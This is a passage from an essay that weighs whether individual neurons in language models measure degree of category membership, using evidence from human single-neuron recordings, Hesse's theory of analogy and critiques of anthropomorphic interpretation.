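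The best-known human recordings come from people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from 993 units in eight patients. Each unit was either a single cell or a small group of cells that the electrodes couldn't separate. Of the 132 units that responded to at least one picture, 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

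One cell fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not for pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. A third unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had called both buildings the Sydney Opera House, so the unit's response matched the patient's belief rather than the actual building.

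Quian Quiroga and colleagues deny that such cells each stand for only one thing. Eight of the 51 units responded to two people, or to a person and an object, though six of the eight were groups of cells, in which different cells may have been responding to each. The number of cells that responded is a better reason for doubt. Suppose that a patient could recognise 10,000 people and things and that each cell responded to only one of them. Patients saw about 94 pictures in the first session, so the chance of including the one that a given cell responded to would be less than 1%. Yet 64 of the 343 single cells (19%) responded to at least one picture. The researchers had chosen some pictures to suit the patient's interests, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

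These recordings provide little evidence about typicality. There is only one Jennifer Aniston, so pictures of her can't be better or worse members of a category in the way that birds can. Only five of the 51 units responded to kinds of animal, such as spiders or horses. The researchers also tested whether units separated the right pictures from the rest, not whether they ranked the right ones. The spike counts were noisy too. Pictures of Aniston produced an average of 4.85 spikes in the first cell, with a standard deviation of 3.59. With six showings of each picture, chance alone would typically make the averages for two pictures differ by about two spikes.

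### From a cell to a person's judgement

If a cell in a person's brain fired strongly for robins and weakly for penguins, its firing rate would match typicality better than membership, because the person would still say that a penguin is fully a bird. The rate might also depend on how familiar the animal was, how confident the person felt, or how much attention the picture attracted.

A useful experiment would compare how cells respond to birds and to fruit. If firing measures membership, a bird cell should respond as strongly to penguins as to robins, while a fruit cell should respond less to tomatoes than to apples. If firing measures typicality, the bird cell should also respond less to penguins than to robins. A cell can be selective without contributing to a judgement, so researchers would then have to change the cells' firing and see whether people's judgements changed.

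Artificial networks, where such interventions are easy, provide evidence of this. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* reports that Grace Lindsay's team found neurons in an image network that fired only when certain objects were present, but that these neurons had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things.

The argument from biology therefore assumes that biological neurons have a certain property and infers that artificial neurons have it too, but nobody has established that assumption. Making artificial neurons more like biological ones would not establish it.

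### When an analogy supports a conclusion

The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), divides any analogy into three parts. When physicists compare gas molecules with billiard balls, the positive analogy consists of the properties that both are known to share, such as moving and colliding. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as colour. The neutral analogy consists of properties not yet known to be shared or different, and it makes the comparison useful because it suggests what to investigate next.

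On Hesse's view, an argument from analogy has force if the shared properties are causally connected, in the better-known case, to the property one wants to infer, and if no known difference between the cases affects that connection. Collisions cause billiard balls to push on the sides of a table, so it is reasonable to expect colliding molecules to push on the walls of a container. The balls' colour plays no part in this, so the difference in colour does not weaken the argument.

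Biological and artificial neurons both have weighted inputs and a non-linear output, so these features belong to the positive analogy. But no one has shown that these features make a biological neuron's firing a measure of category membership, so Hesse's causal condition is not met. Spikes, dendrites and timing belong to the negative analogy. We cannot tell whether they matter as little as a difference in colour until someone explains how a biological neuron's firing would come to measure membership.

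The analogy can support more modest conclusions. An artificial neuron can give the same total for very different inputs, as with "grenade" and "spatula". One could reasonably expect the same of brain cells, to the extent that they also add up their inputs.

### Reading too much or too little into a network

One tempting mistake is anthropomorphism, which here means treating a human concept as if it were in the network because the network's behaviour fits it. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), criticise a common form of this reasoning: if a model works like the brain, its activity will correlate with the brain's; it does correlate; therefore it works like the brain. This is a fallacy, since something else could produce the same correlation. Pichat and colleagues' best evidence that activation measures membership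 is that some neurons respond more to stronger repetition. This evidence has the same weakness, since the activation could reflect strength or confidence instead.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that image networks can predict brain activity and people's choices well while relying on different features from people, such as texture instead of shape. They recommend experiments that vary one feature at a time, which can distinguish between explanations that an overall prediction score leaves unresolved.

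Many scientists instead conclude from the successes of such networks that low-level details hardly matter, according to The Transmitter, because whole networks produce humanlike output even though artificial neurons are so unlike real ones. GPT-2, for example, was especially good at predicting brain responses to sentences. But the studies that found this fit a separate model relating many artificial units to the brain data, so they support a comparison between whole systems. If the details of neurons don't matter, it is harder to justify a claim about a single artificial neuron by pointing to a single cell.

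The opposite mistake is anthropocentrism, which here means dismissing whatever a network does because people do it differently. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), warn against concluding that a system lacks an ability merely because one can describe its workings in simpler terms. A neuron in GPT-2 XL calculates a weighted sum, but that alone does not show that it has no category, just as a brain cell's chemistry does not show that a person has no concepts.

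Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used the term "alien concepts" for properties that a neuron might track but people have no word for. Some might be statistical patterns that help predict the next token, and others might be natural ways of dividing the world that people have not yet discovered. For this reason, Pichat and colleagues think the word "polysemantic" may itself be anthropocentric, and they compare people who use it to inhabitants of a flat world who see only a slice of one with more dimensions.

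The possibility is real, but one could use it to excuse any result. By Goodman's argument about similarity, any hundred tokens share countless properties, so one could call any list of tokens an alien concept. Pichat and colleagues also say that looking for agreement between activation and cosine was a partly anthropocentric approach that "could only lead to" the mismatch they found. If the mismatch was bound to appear, we can learn little from it about how the neurons' categories are organised.

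Researchers could better distinguish an alien concept from an arbitrary mixture by looking at how the neuron affects the rest of the network. Neuron 113 adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, whether the token is "Denmark" or "vanilla". Researchers could switch the neuron off for countries alone, then for flavours alone, and see which next-word predictions got worse. If the same kinds of prediction got worse in both cases, countries and flavours would have something in common that the network uses, even if people have no name for it. If different kinds got worse, the neuron would more probably have two separate functions.

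### The analogy as a source of hypotheses

Pichat and colleagues reply to much of this by calling their comparisons heuristic, meaning that they use human psychology as a source of ideas for explaining networks. They also warn against confusing the observer with the system observed. On this reading, artificial and biological neurons need not work alike.

Analogies can be useful in this way, by suggesting where to look in the human brain. Katharina Dobs and colleagues, whose research The Transmitter also describes, trained a network to recognise faces and objects and found that different units specialised in each. They then tried food, expecting no specialisation because there was no evidence of it in the human visual system, but the network developed it anyway. Other teams have since studied people and found brain areas that specialise in food.

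If the comparison with brain cells is only a source of ideas, however, it is not evidence that activation measures membership. The argument from the transfer function must then be dropped, and "degree of membership" is only a provisional name for activation.
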